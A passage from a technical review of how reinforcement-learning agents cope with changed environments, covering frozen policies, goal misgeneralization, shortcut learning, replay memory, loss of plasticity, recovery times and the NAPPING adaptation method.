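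The agent fails when the keys are swapped because rule 2 works only if the yellow key opens the door, and its condition doesn't check this. A failed attempt changes nothing, so rule 2 applies again at every step. A rule for trying other keys would help only if the developer had thought of it beforehand and the agent could remember which key had failed.

### Fixed strategies under altered rules

Kejriwal and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter in two games. The first was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Normally both get 6 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. Thirty strategies played one another for 100 rounds per pair, first with these payoffs and then with 20 altered versions. (The game isn't zero-sum, so the researchers used relative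 scores, where the two players' results add up to 1.)

Let $A^-(i,m)$ be strategy $i$'s score against strategy $m$ before the change, $A_j^+(i,m)$ its score under change $j$, and $n$ the number of strategies. The study's two measures are the robustness of a strategy and the impact of a change:

$$r_i^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \neq i} A_j^+(i,m), \qquad \mathrm{Impact}(j) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq m}\left|A_j^+(i,m) - A^-(i,m)\right|$$

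The strategies that always cooperate or always defect varied most, with robustness between about 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the payoffs. Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, stayed within a narrow range. Because it copies, it is the lone cooperator at most once more than it is the lone defector over a match, so the two outcomes nearly cancel for most payoffs. A pure defector is never the lone cooperator, so it does badly whenever the lone cooperator earns more. Tit-for-Tat mostly ties with its opponents before and after the change, so its steadiness does not indicate strong play.

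A relative score can also hide a large change. In one version, players got 20,000 points each if they chose differently and 60 each if they chose alike. Every strategy scored exactly 0.5 because both players always earned the same amount, but that amount could vary by a factor of more than 300. An evaluator should therefore report the raw points too.

The second game was two-player poker, with ten strategies, five rule changes and 1,000 hands per pair. The most disruptive change made players exchange hands before the showdown, with an impact of about 0.09. The next most disruptive, at 0.07, made players either bet everything or fold after the first three shared cards. Six of the ten strategies fold at that stage whenever the opponent bets everything. That is cautious play in ordinary poker, but under the new rule players can only stay in by betting everything, so these strategies would give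 up every hand in which the opponent did so first.

A player that chose its actions at random had the highest average robustness in poker. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that rule changes can't easily disrupt a strategy that has no pattern. A simpler explanation is that the random player was already winning. Before any change, one of the more elaborate strategies ended up with only 24 per cent of the money against it. The robustness measure averages scores after the change without subtracting the scores before it, so it partly measures how strong a strategy was to begin with.

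### How a frozen network responds

One way a frozen network can fail in a changed world is that its inputs don't show the change. After the key swap, the agent sees the same images as in training, so the network produces the same Q-values and rates the wrong action as highly as it did when that action was right.

Other changes lead the agent into states unlike any it trained on, and the network has to extrapolate. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs for unfamiliar inputs often drift towards one constant answer. This is close to the answer that would have been best in training if the network had to ignore its input:

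$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the $N$ correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures error. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. Training tunes the weights to patterns in the training data, so an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal, which fades further from layer to layer. The drift occurs because the output then comes mainly from the biases, which don't depend on the input.

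Suppose a network learns to play by copying an expert who moves forward on 60 per cent of steps. In very unfamiliar surroundings, its output should drift towards the expert's overall frequencies, and an agent that always takes the most likely action would move forward. This is only a plausible expectation, because Kang and colleagues tested image and text models, not reinforcement-learning agents. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network.

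### Why an easier task can be harder for the agent

Performance can fall even when a change makes the task easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the memory of Atari games to create simpler versions. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so agents learn to judge where the ball is from the opponent's position. This stops working in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, even though the ball is still visible.

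Researchers call this a shortcut. It is hard to spot in advance because maps showing which parts of the image influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that tracked the ball.

IMPALA, the best of the standard agents in this study, lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 altered games. About 130 people tried the same versions, and their scores rose in 13 of the games. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image ignored colour changes but did badly on most gameplay changes. The best of them, which use decision trees, lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in nine games.

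These figures probably overstate the gap. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 versions partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often simplifications hurt performance. People also had 15 minutes with each new version and could learn as they played, while the agents were frozen. The evidence that agents rely on shortcuts is still convincing, because an agent that tracked the ball would not need the opponent to move.

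### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past monsters and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so training had not taught the agent to distinguish them.

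This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The "goal" is a description that fits the agent's behaviour, and several descriptions may fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested "go right" against "go to the wall" by letting the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values beside the wall, and the coin had no clear effect on them, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

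Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the altered levels without reward, so its policy was no longer frozen.

A few examples that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one are not always enough to teach an agent the right goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 per cent of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the possible reward, so training does little to correct it. In two of their three tasks,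 about 10 per cent of levels had to distinguish the two goals for agents to learn the right one.

Choosing training levels with high regret (the return lost compared with the best policy) gave better results, because the wrong goal loses the most return on those levels. The best version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, but it required the exact best possible return. With estimated returns, the same method did worse than ordinary random sampling in a task with keys and chests.

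Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that the wrong goals are fairly predictable. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects. In about 90 per cent of pairs, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from early training persisted after the agent had trained on a new one. In an earlier maze by Langosco and colleagues, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, favouring colour over shape. An evaluator would therefore have to test each agent's preferences.

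### The case for freezing

Many of these failures involve agents that trained on a single version of the world. Domain randomization varies the environment during training, so that one policy has to work in all the versions. If this succeeds, the frozen policy can't forget what it learned, and a false alarm can't make the agent discard it. Its behaviour is also easier to check, because its weaknesses don't change. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a systematic search for such weaknesses, which moves the ball around a simulated football pitch to find situations where a strong policy does much worse than other policies.

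Some of the best evidence on frozen policies comes from drone racing. Drones fly at over 80 kilometres an hour and a single crash can destroy one, so learning a new track by trial and error is impractical. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained one policy on many generated tracks at once and replaced each track when the policy stopped improving on it. The frozen policy completed 69.8 per cent of unseen tracks. Policies trained on a single track completed none, and one crashed when a gate was added on the path it already flew. The general policy also completed all four real tracks in the test, although in simulation it was about 15 per cent slower than policies trained for each track.

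Varied training also helps policies cope with changes in physics. *GzDRL* (2026) tested policies on a simulated drone balancing a pole, with mass and other properties varying by up to 10 per cent. A policy trained with that variation earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for one trained on fixed values. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained without variation fell over immediately on the real robot, even though such a policy had survived about as often as the others in simulation.

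Varied training protects a frozen policy best against the kinds of change its developers anticipated. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compares three policies on a slope. The robot fell in nine of ten trials with a policy trained only on flat ground without variation. It sometimes succeeded with a policy trained on varied friction, and it did well with one trained on slopes.

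Training a policy on wider variation does not always improve its performance, even when the training range includes the test conditions. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, with no variation and with four widths of variation. In the harder test, properties such as mass differed from normal by 15 to 30 per cent. Policies whose training covered that range did not consistently beat those with narrower training. In one task, spinning an object with a finger, policies trained on differences of up to 15 per cent did well outside that range. Wide variation makes the learning problem harder and leaves less practice in each condition. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), it can also make a policy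 too cautious for fast, precise work.

Some frozen policies cope with changes outside their training. In *RL-100* (2025), robots averaged 90 per cent success on four unseen variations, including one in which water replaced loose nuts. The learned behaviour probably still worked in these cases. When it doesn't, as with a robot whose load reaches 80 per cent of its own weight, the policy itself may have to change. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, handle such loads by adapting a learned model of the robot's dynamics and training the policy to match. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues for training in many different worlds, but concludes that an agent facing a new one also needs a way to update itself.

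A frozen network with a memory can do some of this updating without changing its weights. If the working key varied during training, such a network could learn to try the blue key after the yellow one failed. It would then pass the key-swap test, but only because it had trained on the swap. An evaluator should therefore ask what each developer varied in training, and over what range, before counting a change as unseen.

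### Recognizing each failure

A frozen agent without memory between tasks has the same chance of passing a given task no matter when it attempts the task. Its performance curve should therefore drop at the change and then stay level, apart from chance variation. With 40 trials and a true pass rate of 20 per cent, the difference between the first ten novel tasks and the last ten has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A rise of 10 points would suggest that the later tasks were easier or that the agent was learning after all. Running the tasks in reverse order would distinguish between these explanations.

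The level of the curve rarely identifies the cause of the failure, so the evaluator also needs a log of states, actions and outcomes:

| Failure | Performance curve | Log | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule's assumption is false | Drops at once on tasks that use the rule | The same rule applies repeatedly and nothing changes | Replace that rule and rerun the task |
| A familiar state needs a new action | Drops at once and stays level | Q-values are the same as before the change | Force a different action in that state |
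| The state is unfamiliar | Drops most on tasks least like training | The agent gets stuck, dies early or takes one action in many different states | Increase the change gradually |
| A shortcut has stopped working | Drops although people find the task easier | Actions follow an irrelevant object | Alter only that object |
| The agent pursues the wrong goal | Reward drops but survival does not | The agent reliably reaches the wrong place | Move the intended target |

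Detecting a wrong goal requires more than a record of passes and failures. Langosco and colleagues classed a run as a failure of ability if the agent died or got stuck, and as a failure of goal if it reached the end without the coin. They also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident, since an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the same behaviour twice, once for reaching the cheese and once for reaching the corner. A high score for the corner and a low score for the cheese is good evidence that the agent can still find its way but is heading for the wrong place.

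## Agents that keep training after the change

An online agent keeps running its training algorithm after the change, so it can replace behaviour that a frozen agent would repeat indefinitely. With enough experience, it could learn to use the other key, or to follow the ball instead of the opponent's paddle. How long this takes depends largely on the algorithm. Two of the most widely used algorithms are the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probability of each action directly.

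### Correcting one Q-value

Suppose the agent in the grid picks one key per task. The right key earns a reward of 1, and the wrong key ends the task with 0. Before the swap, the agent has learned a value of 1 for the yellow key and 0 for the blue one. No later rewards follow the choice, so the Q-learning update for key $k$ reduces to

$$Q(k) \leftarrow Q(k) + \alpha\left[r - Q(k)\right]$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, every failure removes a tenth of the yellow key's value, which falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. It never reaches zero, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action never switches. To switch, the agent has to try the blue key by chance. One success raises the blue key's value to 0.1, and the yellow key's value drops below that after 22 failures. With two successes, the blue key's value is 0.19 and 16 failures are enough.

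A higher learning rate would speed this up. At a rate of 0.5, one success and two failures would change the agent's preference, but the values would also swing widely whenever a working key jammed.

The chance of trying the blue key depends on how often the agent acts at random. A DQN agent usually acts at random often at the start of training and less often as it improves. If it still picks a random key on 10 per cent of tasks, it takes the blue one on 5 per cent and has an 87 per cent chance of trying it within 40 tasks. If the rate has dropped to 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent, so most trials of NovPhy's length would end before the agent had any evidence that the blue key works.

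### Old experience in the replay memory

A DQN stores each step in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. For each sample, it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

$$L(\theta) = \left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right]^2$$

where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights that keeps the target steady. In a stable environment, reusing old steps lets the agent learn more from each one. After the swap, though, the memory still contains successes with the yellow key, and every time the agent trains on one, the value goes back up.

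If the agent trains on the memory for long enough, the yellow key's value settles at the fraction of its stored attempts that succeeded. If the memory holds 1,000 successes from before the change, 40 failures lower the value only to 0.96, and it would take 1,000 failures to lower it to 0.5.

In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) found both problems when they changed the rewards in a simple world where an agent collects items. DQN failed completely when the rewards shifted gradually, which they traced mostly to poor exploration and the handling of the replay memory. It became much more stable once they adjusted both to the known times of the changes, but an agent that isn't told these times would have to detect them itself.

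Prioritized replay, a common refinement, makes this problem worse. It samples a step more often when the agent's estimate for it is badly wrong, which normally concentrates training where the agent has most to learn. But once the agent's estimate of the yellow key's value has fallen to 0.1, a stored success has an error of 0.9 and a new failure has an error of 0.1, so the outdated step gets priority. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, tested prioritized replay on HalfCheetah, a simulated running body. They changed friction and joint damping halfway through a million training steps, with a memory large enough to keep every old step. After the largest change, the agent using prioritized replay earned an average reward of about 5,200, compared with 11,800 when nothing changed.

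Their own method, DEER, earned about 9,900 after the same change. It detects the change from the rewards and then gives each old step the priority

$$p = 2\sigma\left(-\left|Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right|\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A step whose value hasn't changed, such as walking down the corridor, gets a priority of 1, and a step whose value has changed gets less. The weakness is that $Q_{\text{new}}$ is what the agent is still trying to learn, so the priorities are probably least reliable just after the change.

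Emptying the memory is simpler. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) reports that this substantially sped up adaptation in Dreamer, the family of agents that learn a world model and train their policy on imagined experience. But a false alarm would then discard good data, and even a correct one removes everything the agent knew about unchanged parts of the environment. The paper instead proposes sampling each step with priority

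$$p_i = c\,\beta^{\nu_i} + \left(|L_i| + \epsilon\right)^a$$

where $\nu_i$ is the number of times the agent has trained on step $i$ and $L_i$ is the world model's latest error on it. The other symbols are constants. Since $\beta$ is below 1, new steps start with a high priority that fades with use, so no alarm is necessary.

Another option is to delete only the old steps that resemble new ones. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a test of this method in a small grid where the reward changed in one area. The agent adapted while storing about 25,600 steps. Agents with ordinary replay buffers of several sizes, up to 1.8 million steps, either failed to adapt or adapted and then got worse again. The grid had only 256 distinct states, so it was easy to tell which old steps were out of date. This would be harder with camera images.

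Balloch trained different parts of a Dreamer agent on different samples. The world model trained mostly on new or poorly predicted steps. The critic, which estimates future reward, trained on imagined sequences where its error was large. The policy trained on sequences where the critic's error was small, because the policy learns badly from very inaccurate estimates. When the thigh of a simulated walker became shorter, this agent adapted about 1.5 times as fast as one with uniform sampling. It was no faster than Curious Replay, though its results varied less over five runs.

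### Correcting a policy

PPO avoids stale replay because it collects a batch of experience with its current policy, trains on it and throws it away. For each action it estimates the advantage $\hat{A}$, meaning how much better the result was than the critic predicted. It then maximizes

$$\min\left\{\rho\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right\}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

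where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ further from 1 than $\varepsilon$, which is often 0.2.

Suppose the agent picks the yellow key with probability 0.98 and the critic predicts a return of 1. The key fails, so the advantage is −1 and PPO lowers the probability. PPO's objective does not improve further once the probability falls below 80 per cent of its old value, so the first batch takes it to about 0.78. Further batches take it to 0.63, 0.50 and 0.40, after which the agent chooses the blue key more often than the yellow one. Four batches is close to the best case, because each update may stop well short of the limit and a real batch may contain thousands of steps.

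The larger risk is that the agent stops receiving any reward. In the full grid, an agent that stops using the yellow key doesn't necessarily pick up the blue one. It may turn left, walk into a wall or drop the key, all of which earn nothing. As these failures accumulate, the critic learns to predict zero. Each further failure then matches the prediction, so the advantage is zero and the update no longer favours any action. The agent has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn more about how to get there.

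Steinparz and colleagues found that PPO recovered better than DQN from both gradual and abrupt reward changes. PPO failed as well when they altered the observations severely. Their remedy was to reward the agent for surprise. They replaced the task reward $r^{\text{task}}$ with

$$r = \alpha\, r^{\text{obs}} + \beta\, r^{\text{rew}} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\, r^{\text{task}}$$

where $r^{\text{obs}}$ and $r^{\text{rew}}$ are the agent's errors in predicting the next observation and the reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Parts of the environment that have changed then become worth visiting even if they pay nothing, and this helped PPO recover. The drawback is that an agent can get stuck on something that always surprises it, such as a screen showing random pictures.

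### Losing skills that still work

Even when an update corrects the right value, it can damage others, because a network uses the same weights in many situations. For example, suppose a linear model has three weights, all 0.4. The value of using the key at the door is $w_1 + w_2$ and the value of walking down the corridor is $w_1 + w_3$, so both are 0.8. The key then fails, and the target for using it is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update lowers $w_1$ and $w_2$ by 0.08 each. The door's value falls to 0.64, but the corridor's also falls, to 0.72, although the agent learned nothing about the corridor. Many such updates can erase skills the agent still needs, such as finding its way to the door.

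Balloch tried to limit the damage by making a world model represent named concepts, such as "a mug is in the microwave", in separate parts of the network. The model trained on recorded demonstrations of 90 robot tasks, then kept learning online in new ones. It adapted more efficiently than versions without concept labels when the robot had to grasp a different object or when a new obstacle blocked its path. It had no clear advantage when only the starting position of the object or robot changed, probably because the labels recorded which objects were present but not where they were.

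### When an agent trained on a fixed dataset goes online

Agents trained only on recorded data can also collapse in performance when they start learning online, even if the environment hasn't changed. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) trained policies for three simulated bodies, using three datasets of different quality for each, and then let the policies learn online in the same environment. For two of the three bodies, every agent fell to nearly random performance before it recovered.

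A suspected problem is that the agent's value estimates are inflated for states missing from the dataset. Suppose an agent values its usual action at 0.8 and an alternative at 0.5. The alternative leads to a state that never appeared in the data, where the network happens to predict a return of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the alternative gives a target of 1.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, about three tries raise its value above 0.8, and the agent abandons a good action for a bad one. Only further experience of the unfamiliar state corrects the mistake.

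Algorithms that penalize unfamiliar actions largely prevented the drop in these tests, but they often improved slowly. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that the right precaution depends on whether the trained policy or the dataset performs better. When the policy was better, methods that stayed close to it did better in 24 of 32 settings. The most effective of these methods was usually to collect 5,000 steps of new experience before the first update. When the dataset was better, methods that kept replaying it did better in 19 of 23 settings. After a novelty, replaying the dataset could hurt performance because it records the old rules.

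The drop also seems larger when the task changes. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the relative losses of three methods on a simulated runner were five to eight times as large on a new task as on the original one. The drops were temporary. For the paper's own method, the median recovery time over 24 runs was 12,000 steps, and every run recovered within 38,000.

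For an agent of this kind, a false alarm that starts training could therefore do much more harm than wasting computation. An evaluator can measure this harm by switching on learning in a trial where nothing changes. Without that control, it is hard to separate the drop in performance caused by a novelty from the drop caused by starting to train.

### Networks that become harder to train

Long training can leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialized network. An online agent may therefore be worse at learning the new rules than a freshly initialized one.

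Some causes of a network's reduced ability to learn are visible inside it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists units that output zero for every input and so stop learning, weights that grow very large, and internal features that become too similar to one another. These don't always occur together. The survey groups the remedies into periodic resets of the network, changes to its architecture, and continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitializing a few little-used units.

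There is still no agreed explanation for loss of plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two causes and focuses on one, gradients that become too weak. (A gradient is the direction and size of the correction to the weights.) In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that gradients become too strong in PPO agents that control continuous movements. These agents add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each action, and $\sigma$ tends to shrink during training. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the gradient then grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and the sharpness of the loss surface at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes about 10 times as large and the surface about 100 times as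 sharp, so weight updates that used to be safe can overshoot.

Grieco and colleagues tested PPO on a simulated four-legged robot whose friction with the ground changed every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapsed after about 4 million steps. Penalizing large weights, an established remedy, prevented the collapse and kept $\sigma$ from shrinking as much. Standard PPO did just as well without the penalty when it was given the same schedule for $\sigma$. Reducing the learning rate as $\sigma$ shrank also prevented the collapse, but rewards stayed slightly above 2,000 instead of reaching about 4,000 because the agent was stable but didn't explore enough.

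Most work on plasticity uses repeated changes over millions of steps, but a second experiment by Grieco and colleagues suggests that it is also relevant to a trial with one change. They trained a simulated seven-joint arm to reach targets, locked one joint and continued training. Agents whose $\sigma$ they reset to its initial value solved the new task within 100 rounds of training, while those that kept their low $\sigma$ lagged far behind. The difference carried over to a real arm, which they tested on 50 target points per method. The reset came exactly when the joint locked, so an agent that isn't told about the change would need a detector to trigger it.

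Resetting or protecting the network doesn't solve every problem. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations in three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the noise increased. But combining resets with layer normalization worked less well than resets alone. In the noisiest, hardest settings, the agents failed mainly because their value estimates became unstable.

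### How long recovery takes

The best argument for an online agent is that its developers need to assume very little about the change. PPO, for example, has no list of possible novelties and no special procedure for replacing a key. In one of Balloch's experiments, it earned an average reward of 0.973 before the keys swapped and eventually reached 0.971 after the swap. When lava became safe to cross, it found the shortcut, and its average reward rose from 0.972 to 0.991.

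The argument against continuing to train after the change is that recovery takes a long time. In the original NovGrid test, Balloch and colleagues trained PPO for 500,000 steps on a six-by-six grid before swapping the keys. PPO then needed 300,000 steps to recover, or roughly 1,200 attempts at the task, judging by the average length of an attempt before the change. A trial with 40 novel tasks would have recorded almost none of that recovery.

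Recovery time varies considerably between set-ups, even for the same algorithm and the same change. In Balloch's later experiments, PPO took 1.5 million steps to recover in one set-up and 2.25 million in another, which used an eight-by-eight grid. A published figure for PPO therefore can't replace running PPO in the evaluator's own environment.

To find out how much exploration matters, Balloch compared PPO alone with ten versions that each added an exploration method. The table gives average recovery times in millions of steps for some of them:

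| Method | Keys swap | Lava becomes deadly | Walker's thigh lengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets: random noise in the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| RE3: reward for visiting varied states | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| ICM: reward for surprising effects of the agent's own actions | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

Adding noise helped in all three cases, but rewarding surprise helped in none. Balloch suggests that ICM does badly because it ignores changes the agent didn't cause. The averages leave out runs that never recovered, so they may make an unreliable method look better than it is.

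Recovery time is again misleading when a change is helpful. When lava became safe, ICM tied for the fastest recovery, at about 20,500 steps with no variation, although it often failed to find the shortcut. The recovery threshold is 95 per cent of an agent's best performance after the change, so an agent that keeps to the old route already meets it.

A world model can reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. Balloch compared PPO with DreamerV2 and WorldCloner, the agent that learns explicit rules. When a rule fails, WorldCloner corrects it and uses the new rules to simulate further experience. It can then imagine standing at the door with the useless key many times over, which lowers the value of going there and makes it explore sooner. In these tests, 40 per cent of its training experience was imagined:

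| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys swap | 2.25 million steps | 0.53 million | 0.98 million |
| Lava becomes safe | 0.14 million | Never | 0.08 million |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2.08 million | 1.05 million | 1.07 million |

DreamerV2 needed the fewest real steps for the key swap but made 382 million policy updates, compared with 1.6 million for WorldCloner. DreamerV2 never discovered that the lava had become safe, because its policy trained only inside the world model, which still predicted that lava was deadly. These figures are averages of only three runs. WorldCloner also received a symbolic description of the grid, which a robot with a camera wouldn't have.

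Domberg and Schildbach tested the same general approach on robots, using DreamerV3. A rise in the world model's prediction error starts the training, and the agent leaves all experience from before the change out of the replay memory. Training stops when the reward, the prediction errors and several internal measures of learning have settled:

| System | Change | Behaviour stabilized after | Result |
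|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | One random joint at half its gear ratio | Under 10,000 steps (2 minutes) | Slightly less reward than before |
| Simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot | Motors in one hind leg limited to a third of their speed | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) | Stable walking |
| Model car | Transfer from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) | Reward as in simulation after about 40,000 steps |
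| Model car | Socks on the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps | Slower driving, slightly less reward |

These times are impressive for agents that had no description of the fault, and short enough to be useful on a real machine. However, each agent had first trained at length (25 million steps for ANYmal), and the tasks rewarded progress continuously, so reward never vanished as it can in the grid. The ANYmal average covers nine runs and excludes another that the system eventually abandoned because its measures never settled. Some of the walkers also kept walking almost normally after the damage, so separating learning from robustness would require a comparison with a frozen copy of the agent.

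### Exploring on a real machine

Recovery that takes minutes in a fast simulator can take days when the agent acts more slowly. At the model car's rate of 20 actions a second, 300,000 steps would take just over four hours and 2.25 million would take about 31 hours. If 5 per cent of actions were random, the car would make an average of one random movement a second.

Some of those movements do damage. After its transfer to the real track, the car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. Domberg and Schildbach point out that a reinforcement-learning agent must make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it, which often rules the method out. They suggest adding a supervising controller that blocks dangerous actions. This controller would need its own model of what is dangerous, and the novelty might make that model wrong too.

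Wang and colleagues give the example of hospital heating and cooling, where the existing policy may waste energy but keeps patients comfortable. Letting a new policy explore could leave a ward unacceptably cold, and engineers couldn't test different learning rates with patients present. One way to limit the harm is to follow the old policy for most of each attempt and explore only near the end, when a mistake has less time to do damage. As its performance improves, the agent starts exploring earlier in the attempt. This works only if the old policy is still safe after the change. In the grid, the old policy would carry the yellow key to the door every time, and the agent would have to go back for the blue one.

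An evaluator testing agents for such settings should report the worst performance as well as the average. Wang and colleagues use

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \dots) - p_0}{p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the performance of the original policy and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the returns during online learning. After a novelty, $p_0$ should come from a frozen copy in the changed environment, so that the score measures only the harm that learning adds. If the frozen copy earns 0.5 and the online agent falls to 0.1 before reaching 0.9, the degradation is −80 per cent. AP would record only the 0.9, and an operator might well prefer to keep the frozen policy running while a copy learns in a simulator.

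## Agents with a separate component for adaptation

Running the old policy while a copy learns limits the damage from exploration, but the copy still needs many updates, any of which can harm a working skill. An adaptive agent keeps most of its trained behaviour unchanged and uses a separate component to adapt. Depending on the design, this component changes the agent's actions in certain situations, the agent's world model, a planner's description of the task, or an estimate of conditions the agent can't observe.

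### Replacing actions where the old policy fails

NAPPING (Novelty Adaptation Principles Learning) adds a list of exceptions to a trained network, such as that of a DQN or PPO agent, while keeping the network itself frozen (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023, *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning*). Each exception, called an "adaptation principle", is a rule of the form "in this kind of situation, if the old policy would do x, do y instead".

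NAPPING groups situations of the same kind using the network's internal representation, the numbers that reach the output layer. The output layer can only separate actions with straight boundaries, so training should have placed states that need the same action close together. Two images can be close in this representation even if they differ in many pixels.

Dividing the space into a regular grid would take far too many boxes. With 64 numbers and ten intervals for each, there would be $10^{64}$. NAPPING instead creates Voronoi cells, which need only one centre per region. If $z$ is the representation of a state and $z_i$ are the stored centres, cell $i$ contains every state that is at least as close to $z_i$ as to any other centre:

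$$V_i = \{z : \lVert z - z_i \rVert \le \lVert z - z_j \rVert \text{ for all } j\}$$

An evaluation function scores the immediate result of each action, and a threshold separates good actions from bad ones. In Angry Birds, for example, the score is the number of pigs destroyed and the threshold is 1. The method then works as follows:

1. The frozen network proposes an action. If no principle applies, the agent takes it.
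2. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent keeps its old behaviour.
3. If the score is too low, NAPPING makes the state the centre of a new cell and lists the other actions as candidates. The principle is now "open", meaning that the search for a replacement is under way.
4. When a later state falls in the cell and the network proposes the same action, NAPPING tries a random candidate instead and removes it from the list if it fails.
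5. The principle "closes" when only one candidate is left or when a candidate earns the highest possible score. The agent then uses that action throughout the cell.
6. If a closed principle fails in some later state, that state becomes the centre of another cell with its own open principle.

### An example with three actions

Xue and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car whose brakes suddenly weaken. Suppose the car can accelerate, coast or brake, and its network reduces each state to two numbers. An action scores 1 if it leaves a sensible gap to the car in front and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 1.

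At the point (2, 2), the network accelerates as it did in training, so the gap becomes too short and the score is 0. NAPPING creates a cell with coasting and braking as candidate actions. Because there is only one centre, the cell covers every state in which the network would accelerate.

At (3, 2), the network again proposes accelerating. NAPPING happens to try braking, which scores 1, so the principle closes. The car now brakes wherever it used to accelerate.

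At (6, 2), the car in front is further away and braking leaves too large a gap. This point becomes the centre of a second cell. The boundary between the two cells runs halfway between their centres, where the first number is 4. Coasting scores 1 at (6, 2), so the second principle closes too.

A new state at (3, 5) is about 3.2 from the first centre and 4.2 from the second, so the car brakes without experimenting. Both principles apply only when the network's output is to accelerate, so they don't affect states in which it already coasts or brakes.

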